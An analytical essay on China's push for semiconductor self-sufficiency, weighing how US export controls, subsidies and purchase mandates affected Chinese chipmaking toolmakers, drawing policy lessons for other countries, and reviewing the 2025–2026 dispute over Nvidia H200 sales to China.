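Dan Wang argues that American sanctions gave private companies their own reason to want self-sufficiency, which Chinese industrial plans had never done. Huawei had ignored calls to buy Chinese because it needed the best parts to compete abroad. Once it could no longer buy those parts, it had to help Chinese suppliers improve. Wang predicted in 2021 that China would probably make more technological progress in the next decade than it would have without the controls. Within weeks of Huawei's addition to the Entity List, CSET's *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire* had described a new Chinese consensus in favour of self-reliance.

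Allen accepts that the controls made the government and companies more eager for good Chinese tools, and cites YMTC as evidence, but he doubts that this eagerness sped up progress. Chinese toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast before the controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Foreign toolmakers also sold more to China than ever, and the later controls made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get American parts and advice.

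Fast growth before 2018 weakens Dan Wang's case but does not refute it, because growth usually slows as companies get larger. Raising a research budget by 40 per cent takes another $4 million for a company that spends $10 million, but another $80 million for one that spends $200 million. Chinese toolmakers may therefore have needed many new orders just to keep growing at the old rate.

Localisation rates don't settle the matter either. If Chinese toolmakers had about 5 per cent of the home market by value in 2018, which is only a guess, their share doubled by 2021 and doubled again by 2025. It therefore grew by about 26 per cent a year up to 2021, before the sweeping controls of 2022, and by about 20 per cent a year afterwards. In percentage points, it rose by less than two a year in the first period and almost three a year in the second.

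Growth in the overall market, which Allen also stresses, accounts for nearly as much of the toolmakers' success as their higher share. On the same guess, they sold about $0.7 billion of tools in China in 2018. A 21 per cent share in 2025 would be worth about $10 billion, though this figure applies MIR's rate for fab tools to a market total that also includes packaging and testing machines. Market growth alone would have raised their sales to about $2.5 billion, and the higher share alone to about $2.8 billion.

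By the same calculation, foreign companies' sales in China roughly tripled, from $12 billion to $39 billion. This fits Allen's view that the industry still depends on imports. But it is only weak evidence against the idea that orders help suppliers learn, because Chinese toolmakers needed more time on production lines and got it even as foreign competitors sold more.

Dan Wang and Allen disagree less than they seem to. What YMTC and Huawei did strongly supports Wang's claim about companies' motives. His claim that China would progress faster is harder to test, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed without controls. Allen's evidence supports the claim that rapid growth did not require controls more strongly than the claim that controls added nothing.

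### Fear, bans, subsidies and mandates

YMTC's 2019 campaign is the clearest case of a company acting out of fear of a cut-off, because it could still buy American tools. The risk of losing access to those tools had risen, but the Chinese alternatives had not yet changed. State pressure may also have played a part, since YMTC had state owners and, after the ZTE ban, Beijing told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the industry.

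Fear of losing foreign supply probably also explains part of the progress in etching, cleaning and deposition. Most Chinese tools are used for older processes, and fabs could still legally buy foreign tools for those, so an outright ban cannot be the main reason for these gains. Chinese toolmakers had also improved by then, partly because of orders they won before 2018.

Actual bans forced Huawei to give SMIC its most demanding work and left Chinese toolmakers as the only possible suppliers of some advanced tools, but they also took away American parts and expert help that those toolmakers had been using. Allen suggests that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 may have raised demand for Chinese tools without making them harder to build, while those of 2022 and 2023 raised demand but also made the tools harder to build. If he is right, Chinese toolmakers gained more from the threat of controls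 than from the controls themselves. He offers his explanation as one plausible reading and notes that stockpiling could also explain the slower growth after 2021.

Bans also hurt the chipmakers whose orders toolmakers need. Allen writes that the controls set back Chinese flash memory and phone chip design, at least for a time, and IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* argues that the tool controls significantly delayed Chinese AI chips. Shivakumar and colleagues link the controls to a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but this is weak evidence because the broad controls began only in October and can explain little of a full-year fall.

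Subsidies alone can't explain why fabs changed their behaviour after 2018, because the state had been spending heavily since 2014. But more of the money now reached toolmakers. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, more than eight times the 2020 revenue of any Chinese toolmaker except Naura and AMEC. Subsidies and the fear of losing foreign supply also reinforced each other. Fabs worried about supply were more willing to let toolmakers use their production lines, and the extra funding meant toolmakers could send more engineers to fix problems there.

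Official orders to buy Chinese products became firmer only later in the period. In 2024, the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. A 2025 rule reportedly required at least half of the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese. That was too late to explain the rise in the Chinese share between 2021 and 2024, although officials may have applied less formal pressure earlier.

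The 50 per cent rule will make later figures harder to interpret. Half is well above the share of Chinese tools in 2025, whether measured by value or by number of machines, so some fabs will have to buy Chinese tools they would otherwise have rejected. The localisation rate could then rise without any improvement in the tools. According to 이, a worldwide shortage of foreign tools gave fabs another reason to buy Chinese ones in 2026.

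## Lessons for governments that seek self-sufficiency

Governments that want their own chip industry usually rely on the infant-industry argument, which holds that a young industry that cannot compete yet might learn to if the state protected it in the meantime. John Stuart Mill accepted this argument in 1848, provided that the industry would eventually compete unaided. The Irish economist Charles Bastable later added a second condition, that the eventual gains must make up for the early losses.

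### Do the later gains repay the early losses?

The early losses fall mostly on users, who pay more or get worse products. The gains come later, so economists discount them. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. If *B*ₜ is the gain in year *t*, *C*ₜ the cost in that year and *r* the discount rate, Bastable's condition is

Σ (*B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)^*t* > 0,

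where Σ means adding up the results for all years.

A hypothetical country protects its toolmakers for five years, which costs its fabs $100 million a year. From year 6 to year 20, the toolmakers compete without protection and the country gains $60 million a year. The gains total $900 million and the costs $500 million, but the two totals are much closer after discounting. The table also shows the results with a higher discount rate, or if the toolmakers need eight years to learn.

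| Years of protection | Discount rate | Costs, today's value | Gains, today's value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $433 million | $488 million | +$55 million |
| 5 | 9% | $389 million | $314 million | −$75 million |
| 8 | 5% | $646 million | $360 million | −$286 million |

The toolmakers meet Mill's condition in all three cases but Bastable's only in the first. Something similar may have happened in Japan. In 1988 the economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman modeled competition between American and Japanese makers of an early memory chip. In their model, Japanese firms could not have competed abroad without privileged access to their home market, but giving them that access cost Japan more than it gained.

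A government may also count the value of security. If a domestic supplier reduced the expected annual loss from a foreign cut-off by $40 million, the yearly gain in the example would rise to $100 million, and the second case would yield a profit of $135 million. Security is a legitimate reason for protection, but nobody can measure the risk of a cut-off precisely, so officials can justify almost any project by assuming that the risk is high.

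Even an industry that meets both conditions may not need state support. A company that expects later profits to cover its early losses can borrow the money, unless lenders are too cautious or other companies will get much of the benefit. Other companies do benefit in chipmaking. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1994 that a memory chip maker learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. They also found that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a government that pays for this learning helps foreign firms too.

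Subsidies to producers do little to build self-sufficiency if users still buy abroad, because a toolmaker learns too little when few fabs run its machines. The state then pays the early costs without getting the later gains. Producer subsidies work better when buyers will accept a worse product at a discount, as they did with solar panels, or when the subsidies fund research that improves the product before anyone has to buy it.

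### Mandates and tariffs

The most direct way for a government to create first buyers for domestic products is to order companies to buy them. A fab under such a mandate suffers lower yield and delays, and passes some of the cost on to its customers if it can. China now requires half of the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese, but the rule is too recent to show whether such mandates improve the tools.

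A fab can meet a quota for domestic equipment with the purchases that contribute least to self-sufficiency. It might buy domestic cleaning machines, which were already good, but no domestic inspection machines, or it might install domestic tools but process most wafers on foreign ones. A quota also guarantees domestic suppliers sales whether or not their machines improve.

Officials could instead require fabs to test new tools. In the earlier example, each wafer was worth $2,000. If a fab ran 2,000 wafers through a new tool and yield fell by ten percentage points, it would lose $400,000, which the state could easily reimburse. The toolmaker would learn about its tool's worst faults, and the fab could still refuse to buy it. But such a short trial would reveal little about wear and would not give the toolmaker the income that regular orders bring.

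Tariffs make imports more expensive but leave companies free to buy them. The users of imports pay, and the government collects the revenue. A tariff on chipmaking tools has to be very high to outweigh the higher yield of imported ones, and it raises costs for fabs that export. Mill himself came to prefer an annual grant from the treasury, because he thought a tariff was more likely to become permanent.

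India's experience with phones shows that a tariff can create assembly jobs without bringing many orders to domestic chip suppliers. India raised its tariff on imported phones to 20 per cent by 2018 and added production subsidies two years later. Phone assembly grew quickly, but the factories still imported nearly all of their chips. In 2023 World Trade Organization panels found that some of India's tariffs on electronics broke its commitments, so other signatories of the Information Technology Agreement have limited room to copy this policy.

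### Insurance for the first user

China has tried to protect the first buyers of new machines against loss. In 2015 its finance ministry, industry ministry and insurance regulator began a pilot insurance scheme for the first units of major new equipment. The manufacturer took out the policy and the buyer was the beneficiary. The central government refunded 80 per cent of the premium for up to three years if the premium was no more than 3 per cent of the insured value. For a tool insured for $5 million, the highest eligible premium would be $150,000 a year, of which the toolmaker would pay $30,000 after the refund.

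The policy covers repair, replacement or return of a faulty machine and the damage it causes, which helps if a tool breaks down or ruins a batch of wafers. But a tool may lower yield by one percentage point without doing either, and in the worked example each such tool cost the fab $1.2 million a year. An insurer would also struggle to prove whether the tool or the fab's own process caused the loss. If the state covered all yield losses, fabs would have less reason to run the tool carefully.

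There is little direct evidence of how the insurance scheme affected chipmaking tools. In 2026, eleven years after the scheme began, Chang and Yin were still urging fabs to give Chinese tools more trials, so the insurance had not removed the fabs' reluctance. It may still have led to some additional purchases.

### Shared lines and shared ownership

Several companies and the state can also pay for a shared development line, where toolmakers can test machines without risking regular production. In the late 1970s, Japan's government and five of its chipmakers ran a joint research project that gave Nikon and Canon early support to develop lithography machines. The chipmakers then bought the machines in large numbers.

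The United States had less success with GCA, its pioneer in the same type of machine. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers formed the research consortium Sematech, and the Pentagon paid about half its budget. As Chris Miller describes in *Chip War* (2022), Sematech helped GCA develop new machines, which performed well in tests. But chipmakers had already committed to Nikon and did not want to switch, and GCA's owner closed it in 1993. Even when a shared line shows that a machine works, the toolmaker still needs customers.

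Shared lines also process few wafers. In a 1996 study, Irwin and Klenow found that Sematech's members cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent. They may have usefully avoided duplicating one another's work, but Sematech did not make them do more research overall.

A fab that owns part of a toolmaker has another reason to help it, because the fab shares in the profits if the toolmaker sells machines to other customers. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and pledged another €1.4 billion for research, much of it on extreme ultraviolet lithography. Chips made with this technology reached volume production in 2019. Because ASML was already the world's largest maker of lithography machines, the deal is better evidence that customers can finance a difficult project than that they can rescue a weak supplier.

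Ownership by a customer can also tie a supplier too closely to that customer. Rival fabs may fear that a toolmaker will pass details of their processes to its owner, and a supplier whose owner buys everything it makes can become careless, as Shanghai Belling did with its yield. A passive shareholder in both companies gives a fab even less incentive to try a toolmaker's machines than direct ownership does. The Big Fund held shares in both SMIC and AMEC from 2015, but it received the dividends from AMEC while SMIC bore the risk of trying AMEC's machines.

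### What users lose in a closed market

Brazil tried a more drastic policy in the 1980s, when it reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian companies. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in 1995 that the companies improved quickly but never caught up with foreign computers in performance for the price. Businesses and households got less performance for their money for years, and the government reopened the market in the early 1990s. The computers were usable, so the policy failed Mill's condition only because foreign competitors improved as well.

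The cost of closing a market depends on which users bear it, and favouring domestic tools in fabs costs much less than favouring domestic chips in phones. Chinese-owned fabs made chips worth $6.5 billion in 2018, so one percentage point of yield was worth about $65 million to them. Chinese device makers bought chips worth $109 billion that year, and the phones and computers built with them were worth several times more. If inferior chips had cut the value of those devices by even 1 per cent, the device makers would have lost well over $1 billion.

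Suppliers in a closed market may also lose the pressure to improve. Competition among them helps, as the thin margins of Chinese toolmakers suggest, but several weak firms can compete and all stay behind. Officials can better judge suppliers that must also sell abroad, because foreign customers have no duty to buy from them. Selling abroad is now a harder test for Chinese companies, because export controls and security fears may lead a foreign fab to refuse a Chinese tool regardless of its quality.

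### Why Europe and India cannot simply copy China

A large market can support suppliers that a small one can't. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking tools in 2025. If a fifth of that went on etching tools (an invented share), a Chinese toolmaker with half the home market would earn about $4.9 billion. Spending 15 per cent of that revenue on research would give it a budget of about $740 million a year. In a country that bought $3 billion of tools, the same percentages would give a toolmaker only $45 million for research. Even with generous protection, the smaller company would have too few machines in use to learn quickly, so it would have to export almost from the start.

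Europe is unusual because it already has ASML, the research institute IMEC and many of the parts makers that China lacks. But it has few large makers of phones or computers, so European demand for the most advanced chips is small. The European Union's 2023 Chips Act aimed for 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission expected only 11.7 per cent. Also in 2025, Intel cancelled its planned fabs in Magdeburg.

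TSMC's fab in Dresden fits European demand better. It is designed to make chips on older processes for carmakers and industrial companies, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 per cent. The state pays about half of the cost, as it does for many fabs, but these three likely customers have also invested. Most of the technical knowledge still belongs to TSMC, so Europe gains a safer supply of chips more than an independent foundry.

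India's position is closer to China's around 2000. It assembles a growing number of phones for foreign brands but makes few chips. Its chip programme also subsidises producers, paying up to half the cost of approved fabs. Indian companies that choose their own chips for products such as electricity meters, scooters or telecoms equipment could give these fabs their first orders, for chips made on older processes. These companies would be poor customers for advanced chips, so India would learn little about making those from domestic demand.

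Chinese companies changed their behaviour partly because a foreign government had shown that it might cut them off. A German or Indian official's warning of a cut-off is less convincing to a company that has bought American or Japanese machines for decades without trouble. Smaller countries can often improve their security more cheaply by holding spare parts or buying from two foreign suppliers. Friendly governments could also coordinate their purchases to give a new supplier a market large enough to learn in, although each would want the factory in its own country.

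### Selling or withholding technology

If China's drive stalled because domestic suppliers lacked customers, governments that impose export controls face a difficult choice. Continued sales may keep a rival country dependent, while a ban gives that country's suppliers customers but may also cut them off from foreign parts and expertise.

For a government that controls exports, the worst policy is probably to threaten a ban and delay it, because the rival's fabs can use the time to stockpile foreign machines and try domestic ones. The government could instead let its companies sell finished machines reliably but block sales of the parts needed to copy them. The United States has come close to this for older chipmaking tools since October 2022, but its other controls have made Chinese fabs doubt that any American supplier is reliable.

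Selling also lets the buyer use the technology immediately, a drawback that cheaper local competitors cannot offset. This matters most for AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models.

### The dispute over Nvidia's AI chips

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading American designer, sell its H200 to China. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Buyers must have procedures for screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China* adds that China may buy no more than half the number sold in the United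 States. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved sales to China of 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, takes these figures from a House of Representatives committee. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent were for companies the Pentagon links to China's military. The figures count approvals, although McGuire described the chips as "sent to China". A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that "very few" had shipped.

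By then, Beijing was a larger obstacle than Washington to Chinese companies buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Companies that want them must tell officials how many they need and why, and total approvals may stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips each company may buy under its US licence must stay outside the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

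That stockpile is nearly as large as all of Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of the year, so the estimate deserves some caution. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of H200-type sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any likely price. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters or to buyers it does not count as Chinese, or the estimate is too high.

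On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later, a new US rule on renting AI chips abroad took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

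Congress may go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to restrict exports of certain AI chips to China (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Senate proposals would let Congress review individual licences and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

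*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but left the chip dispute unresolved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

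### What each side expects for Huawei's chips

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that American controls had created his Chinese competitors. He said Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the controls and that the competitors had since become "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. In April he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia stood to earn billions from the sales he was defending.

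Supporters of denying China advanced chips and chipmaking tools expect it to fall behind if it can neither buy the best AI chips nor make enough of its own. After a classified briefing, the Republican chairmen of two House committees said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that controls on tools and AI chips had strengthened the American lead. Outsiders can't check the evidence they heard. Brian Mast, one of the two chairmen, had warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely.

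Sales figures support part of Huang's account. According to the research firm IDC, Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 per cent (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026). If IDC measures market share by the number of chips shipped, Huawei shipped about 560,000.

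Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim may cover a later period than IDC's figures or use a different measure, and Huawei admits that such data are hard to collect. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect Chinese companies eventually to supply 90 per cent of the home market.

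Market share is a poor measure of whether domestic chips can do the most demanding work. Chinese AI chips had passed half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia's still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Beijing likewise will let companies buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips for training but wants them to favor Chinese chips for inference, the running of finished models. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wants to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

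This is a more careful form of protection than a full ban, since it reserves orders for Chinese chips where they are closest to good enough. Alibaba and ByteDance are also far more demanding customers than the government offices that once bought Chinese processors. But the two companies bear much of the cost. By late October, a server with eight H200s was offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. At that price, a company buying 10,000 chips would pay about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) more than the year before. American controls also caused some of this increase.

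Selling Nvidia's chips to China would hurt Huawei more if Huawei lacks customers than if it lacks factories. Huawei relies on SMIC, which has no EUV machines, and American controls also restrict the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei can already sell every chip that SMIC can make, another Nvidia H200 mostly adds to China's computing power, and withholding it would not help Huawei sell more. High server prices suggest that chips are in short supply, although they may partly reflect a preference for Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow.

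Over several years, expected orders also affect how much production capacity gets built. SMIC and its suppliers will invest more if they expect Huawei to keep its customers after Nvidia returns. Beijing's import limits give them that assurance even when Washington allows sales, so an American offer to sell may do little to keep China dependent. Controls on chipmaking tools then matter more for Huawei than the rules on Nvidia's H200, because they affect how many of Huawei's reserved orders SMIC can fill.
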